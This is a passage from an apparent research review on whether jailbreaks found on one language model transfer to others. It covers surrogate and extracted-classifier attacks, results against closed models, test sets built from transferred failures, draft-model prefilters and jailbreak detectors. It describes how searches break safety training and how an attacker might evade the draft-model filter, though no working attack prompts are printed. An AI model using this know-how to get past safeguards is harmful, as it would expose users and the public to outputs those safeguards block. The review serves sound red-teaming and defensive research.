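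The timing also doesn't fully fit the explanation. Similarity levelled off early, but the transfer scores did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it would mean their measure misses some of what drives transfer.

For the newly searched strings, the researchers compared the original surrogate with the "best checkpoint" from training. If they chose the checkpoint whose failures transferred best, the comparison favoured the trained model, because it set the best of several results against a single result from the original.

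The results support the limited causal claim that training a surrogate on a target's harmless answers can make the surrogate's failures more predictive of the target's. The evidence that similar representations explain this effect is weaker. Each of the three pairs had one training run, with the same settings for all three, and none of the targets was a closed model.

### Extracting a safety classifier from part of a model

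*Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that safety training creates a classifier inside a model that separates the prompts the model will refuse from those it will answer. If so, a surrogate that approximates only this classifier, rather than the whole model, could be enough to study the model's refusals.

They first checked whether the two kinds of prompt form separate groups in the activations of five open models. For each prompt, they compared its average distance to prompts in its own group (a) with its average distance to prompts in the other group (b):

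silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A prompt with a = 2 and b = 4 scores 0.5, which indicates reasonable separation. A negative score means the groups overlap. In all five models, separation peaked at an internal layer and then declined towards the final layers. This suggests that a model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt well before it finishes processing them.

The researchers then built their approximations from the early layers of each model, with a small added component that learned to predict whether the full model would refuse. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

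F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best classifiers had F1 scores above 80% using as little as a fifth of the model. A classifier with a score like that can still make many errors. If a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, and the classifier also predicts 50 refusals but gets 40 of them right, its F1 is 80% and it misclassifies 20 of the 100 prompts.

Surprisingly, prompts found by attacking a classifier made from half of Llama 2 succeeded on the full model 70% of the time, while attacking the full model directly succeeded only 22% of the time. One likely reason is that misleading a classifier is a simpler goal for a search than making a model produce a particular reply. The researchers checked only whether the model refused, so these rates don't measure how much harmful help it gave.

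The gap between 22% and 70% suggests that a direct search can miss most of a model's failures even when the evaluator has full access to its weights. However, the method builds the classifier from the target's own layers, so evaluators can't use it on a closed model without access to those layers.

### From an open model to a closed one

Shukla and colleagues also ran a small test on a closed system. The program learned on Llama 3.1 8B which known jailbreaks to favor, then applied what it had learned to Grok, xAI's commercial model, where 21% of attempts succeeded. This result is hard to interpret, though the rate is lower than the 82% to 91% they report for several pairs of open models.

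The program transferred a preference for certain jailbreaks rather than a set of prompts that had each broken Llama, so the 21% is not a carry-over rate. The study also reports no success rate for plain requests to Grok, so readers cannot tell how much of the 21% came from the jailbreaks. On the open models, plain requests from the same test set drew harmful replies 44% of the time on average.

Shukla and colleagues call the test preliminary. It involved one source and one target, and the success rate varied considerably with Grok's settings and even with the time of day.

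In a larger comparison, Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition, no attack that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL also worked on the closed Claude Opus 4.5. The weaker open model's failures were therefore a poor guide to those of the strongest closed model. People wrote these attacks to hijack AI agents, so automated jailbreaks might transfer differently. However, Yang and colleagues' improved token strings showed a similar contrast between the open model Vicuna and GPT-4.

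### What a closed interface hides

A test of a closed product measures the model together with everything its provider has put around it. The provider may filter prompts before they reach the model and check replies before the user sees them:

measured success = share of prompts that pass the input filter × share of those that break the model × share of harmful replies that pass the output filter

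Very different systems can therefore produce the same figure, as these invented cases show.

| | Prompts that pass the input filter | Of these, prompts that break the model | Harmful replies that pass the output filter | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 100% | 21% | 100% | 21% |
| Input filter only | 30% | 70% | 100% | 21% |
| Both filters | 50% | 70% | 60% | 21% |

If an open surrogate failed on 70% of the same prompts, it would be a poor guide to the model in the first case and a very good one in the other two. An outside tester usually can't tell these cases apart, because a filter may return an ordinary-looking refusal. The 21% figure is the right one in all three cases for judging how safe the product is today, but the wrong one for studying whether the models share weaknesses.

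Hidden system prompts are another difference between the surrogate and the target. A provider can give its model safety instructions that users never see, while the tester runs the surrogate with different instructions or none. A prompt that works on the surrogate may then fail on the target because of the provider's instructions, even if the two models would respond identically without them.

Providers also change their systems without notice. If a tester runs the search in March and tries the results on B in May, an update in April could make the failures seem specific to the surrogate. Testing might itself prompt a change, since a provider that sees many copies of the same attack can block them. The success rate would then fall during the experiment, and the surrogate whose prompts the tester sent last would seem the least informative.

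Shuffling the prompts reduces this last problem. Sending plain requests at the same time gives a baseline under the same filters and settings, and repeating the test on several days shows how much the results vary. Even with these steps, the test can't distinguish the model's effect on the results from that of its filters.

### What a surrogate's failures and passes reveal

Chang and colleagues' results roughly indicate how much a surrogate can reveal under favourable conditions. The table compares those of their models that had different pretraining data but the same safety data. Its second and third rows follow from their published figures.

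| What the tester knows about a prompt | Chance that it reliably breaks the other model |
|---|---|
| It reliably breaks the surrogate | 58.7% |
| Nothing | About 22% |
| It does not reliably break the surrogate | About 11% |

A prompt that breaks the surrogate is well worth trying on the target, but in this case about four in ten such prompts would not reliably break the target. A pass on the surrogate halves the risk, but about 110 of every 1,000 prompts that the surrogate passes would still be expected to break the target reliably. Both kinds of result are probably less informative when the target is a closed model with its own safety data.

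A surrogate can also pass a test for reasons that don't apply to the target. It may be too small to decode a cipher that the target reads easily, or its developer may have trained it against the search method the tester used. For example, a tester who ran only a token search on R2D2, an open model trained against the strings such a search produces, would find very few failures to try on B, even if B never had that training.

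## Using one model's failures to test and protect others

The developer of model B can also use the 100 prompts that broke model A to test B, check later versions, or build a filter. How useful the prompts are depends on how much the two models' failures overlap.

### Test sets built from transferred failures

If testers search for failures on each model separately, the results are hard to compare, because each model faces different prompts and small changes in the search settings can alter the success rate. A fixed set of prompts is fairer, but it loses its value once developers train on it. As a compromise, *Jailbreak Distillation* proposes that testers search for failures on a few small development models, keep the prompts that break several of them, and repeat the process when the set is no longer useful.

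The researchers took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran four search methods, all of which produce readable prompts, on four open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Their simplest selection rule gives each prompt a score:

score = number of development models that the prompt breaks

The first rule keeps the 500 prompts with the highest scores and breaks ties at random. A second rule goes through the requests in turn and picks the prompt that breaks the most development models not yet broken on that request. A third takes the best prompt for each request and fills the remaining places by score.

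They then tested each set on ten models that had not been used in the selection. These included larger and newer relatives of the development models, models from other families, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Prompts in the set | Average success on the ten models | Pairs of models the set can tell apart | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, no attack | 18.4 | 75.6 | 100 |
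| Random choice from the search results | 53.1 | 86.7 | 95 |
| Highest scores | 81.8 | 71.1 | 77.5 |
| Best for each request | 73.3 | 84.4 | 100 |
| Third rule | 80.3 | 75.6 | 100 |

A set of prompts distinguishes two models if the 95% confidence intervals of their success rates don't overlap. The random set distinguished 39 of the 45 pairs, but the highest-scoring set distinguished only 32, because prompts that break almost every model have similar success rates across models. The highest-scoring set also left out more than a fifth of the requests. It is good for showing that weaknesses exist, but less useful for ranking models.

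The results support the shared-weakness view, at least for readable prompts. When the researchers rebuilt the set without the two Llama development models, the success rate on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Leaving out Gemma lowered the rate on a larger Gemma 2 model from 90.2% to 88.6%. The prompts' success therefore did not depend on having a close relative of the target among the development models.

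In a second test, the highest-scoring set succeeded more than 60% of the time on each of 13 models. These did not include the most resistant of the original ten, a Llama 3 model with "circuit breakers", which interrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful output. The same set succeeded on that model only 7.0% of the time.

### Why such a set overstates transfer

None of the ten models was used to choose the prompts, so 81.8% is a fair estimate of how often the chosen prompts cause similar models to fail. It doesn't measure how often discovered failures transfer in general, because the selection removed most of the prompts that failed to transfer.

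Suppose a search produces 1,000 prompts: 200 general ones that each have a 90% chance of breaking any given model, and 800 others that each have a 30% chance. The average success rate on a new model is 42%. If results are independent across models and a tester keeps only the prompts that break all four development models, about 131 general prompts and 6 or 7 of the others should remain. This remaining set would break a new model about 87% of the time. The rate rises because the tester has kept the prompts that work widely, not because the models have become more alike.

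The random set's 53.1% is closer to the transfer rate of an ordinary search, but it isn't a true transfer rate either, because the pool includes prompts that didn't work on the model they were made for. The pool also contains no token strings, which usually transfer less well.

The same selection can make a model look safer than it is, because prompts that break several development models can't reveal a weakness that only the tested model has. The 7.0% for the circuit-breaker model shows that it resists common attacks, but a search aimed at that model might still find others that work. The researchers stress that their test sets do not replace red-teaming, in which people or programs search a particular system for failures.

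Rebuilding the set can at least guard against memorized prompts. When the researchers made a new set with none of the original prompts, the ranking of the ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.822 with the original ranking (1 would mean an identical order), so about four of the 45 pairs of models changed places. If a model improves greatly on the published set but not on a new one, its developer probably trained it on the published prompts.

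### Keeping old failures as a regression suite

Software developers often keep a test for each bug they fix and rerun the whole set, called a regression suite, after every change. A suite for model B could contain prompts that broke its earlier versions and prompts that broke other companies' models. Running it takes little compute, and it can catch updates that make a model easier to break, such as the one in which GPT-4's resistance to mutated templates fell sharply.

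To interpret a new version's score on the suite, the developer needs to know how a version that is no safer would score. Going by the carry-over rates from Chang and colleagues, if 100 prompts reliably broke the old version, about 61 would reliably break a model from a new pretraining run on the same data. The developer could mistake this drop for a major safety improvement, even though only the random seed changed. The drop may be different for large commercial models.

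Average success rates vary less between runs. When Chang and colleagues compared them, they used half of the first model's responses to choose the prompts that worked best, then measured the success rate on the other half so that lucky successes would not inflate the baseline. A developer could build a regression suite the same way.

Passing a regression suite can also be misleading. If none of 100 randomly chosen prompts works, the true success rate for prompts of that kind is probably below about 3%. But the prompts in a regression suite aren't randomly chosen. The developer already knows about them and may have used them in training. Developers could check for this problem by keeping some prompts out of training and filter design. If those prompts still work while the others fail, the model has learned to refuse particular wordings.

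Passing even the held-back prompts shows only that a model resists old kinds of attack. Hand-written templates had almost stopped working on Llama 3, for example, but a new search still broke it easily. The developer therefore needs to run a fresh search alongside the suite, using the same method and budget on the old and new versions, and add any attacks it finds to the suite.

### Screening prompts with small draft models

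Transfer can also help a developer block attacks. A filter that reads only the prompt is fast but can miss a disguised request. Reading the model's reply as well gives the filter more information, but the main model must write that reply first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, published in May 2026, proposes first giving the prompt to a very small model and checking that model's replies instead.

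In the main tests, a draft model with 125 or 135 million parameters wrote 20 replies to each prompt. The quality of these replies doesn't matter because nobody sees them. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, then labelled each reply safe or unsafe, taking the prompt into account. The system blocked the prompt if more than 15% of the replies (at least four of the 20) were unsafe.

A prompt can be blocked even if it doesn't break the draft model every time. The table shows the chance of blocking a prompt under two rules, assuming each draft is independently unsafe with a fixed probability.

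| Chance that a draft is unsafe | Block if any draft is unsafe | Block if at least four are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 88% | 13% |
| 20% | 99% | 59% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 89% |

If the first row describes harmless prompts, the stricter rule avoids nearly all false alarms but misses most attacks that transfer only weakly. Real drafts of the same prompt resemble one another, so extra drafts add less information than they appear to in the table.

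The better of the two draft models reduced missed attacks by 32.4% on average compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for token strings but less than 8% for prompts from a genetic search. This matches the transfer rates the paper measured, which reached 88% for token strings on some small models but were mostly below 20% for the genetic search. Compared with a filter that read the main model's reply, the new design reduced missed attacks by 17.4% on average, but the standard deviation was 44.7%, so it probably did worse in some cases. It was much faster, detecting attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the other filter took more than 300 seconds in the slowest case.

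The false-alarm rate is less certain. The main results give 98% accuracy on harmless prompts, or about 2% false alarms. An appendix gives 95% accuracy, even though its more lenient threshold of 20% should have produced fewer false alarms. Even 2% may be too many for a busy service. If 1,000 of a million prompts are jailbreaks, the filter would block about 20,000 harmless prompts to catch at most 1,000 jailbreaks. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge questions, and innocent questions about poisons or computer security might cause more false alarms.

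These results are only weak evidence that large and small models share weaknesses. The system also treats a draft model's refusal as a warning sign, so it can catch an attack even when it doesn't transfer. OPT-125M, one of the two draft models, never learned to refuse, so its unsafe replies don't necessarily reflect a shared flaw.

An attacker who knew about the filter could look for prompts that break the main model but leave the draft model's replies harmless. The researchers argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they did not test this claim. Other researchers have searched across models with different tokenizers, so the difference may not be much of an obstacle. If most failures are specific to one model, prompts that evade the filter should also be common.

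### Detectors facing new attacks

A developer can instead train a detector on known jailbreaks, but then needs to know how soon the detector will go out of date. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks were human-written templates that work with many requests. For most of the jailbreaks, the researchers simulated the dates of use from votes on a website that listed jailbreaks, so the timeline is only partly a record of real attacks.

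A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week prevented most of this increase, even when the detector labeled the new prompts itself. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts.

| Training | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
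| Weekly retraining with human labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |

Self-labelling worked because the templates changed slowly enough for the detector to recognize most new ones before it retrained on them. It also needed enough human labels at the start. With only one initial week of human labels, the self-labelled detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while a detector given human labels every week caught 99.8%.

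The detector scored high on familiar templates but did much worse on attacks from automated searches, which were absent from its training data. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 14% of token strings and 10% of prompts from a genetic search.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a second system, active monitoring, which tests what a suspicious prompt can do instead of how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful reply, the system separates the jailbreak from the request and pairs the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It sends these to a small model and raises an alarm if the replies contain at least five different types of harm. Active monitoring caught 79% of the harmful token strings and 51% of the harmful genetic-search prompts, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless prompts in the main dataset.

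Active monitoring relies on transfer between requests, since a jailbreak that works for only one request will not trigger it. In practice it would also rely on transfer between models, because the protected model would usually be larger than the one used for checking. The experiment seems to have used the same small model, Mistral-7B, for both roles, so detection rates may be lower when the models differ. The system acts only after a harmful reply exists, so it is better suited to helping analysts find new attacks than to blocking their first use.

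### Training one model on another's failures

The developer of B could also train B to refuse the prompts that broke A. The closest experiments suggest that this helps mainly against similar attacks, as it did when R2D2 was trained against token strings. Training on another model's refusals can even make a model easier to break.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of using another model's failures. A direct test would train one copy of B on A's failures and another on an equal number of B's own, then run the same new search for failures on both. The two copies should resist about equally well if models share their weaknesses, but the copy trained on B's own failures should do better if most failures are model-specific. The search would need to include methods that supplied no training prompts, because otherwise a copy could score well just by recognizing the style of the prompts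 it was trained on.

### Does the advice from the two camps conflict?

Angell and colleagues' account of weaknesses shared across models is a reason to prefer safeguards outside the model. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, even when the data is unchanged. When there are several runs of the same data recipe, they suggest judging the results across all of them.

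A developer can follow both recommendations, using external filters to prevent harm and separate testing to measure it. A filter can recognize a harmful reply regardless of which weakness produced it, so filters are useful even if each model has its own failures. Testing each model separately is still useful even if models share most of their weaknesses, because some failures come from weaknesses they don't share.

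The two views do conflict over what a developer can safely skip. If failures are widely shared, a company with several models could search one thoroughly and test the rest with the prompts it finds. If they are not, this approach would miss many failures. A draft-model filter similarly relies on the assumption that failures transfer.

Using the same failures for both training and testing is also risky. If a developer trains its detector on the 100 prompts and then tests the product with them, the product will pass, but an unfamiliar attack missing from the test could still get past the detector. A new search on the complete product would show which failures users can trigger, and a search on the model without its filters would show which failures the filters have to stop.
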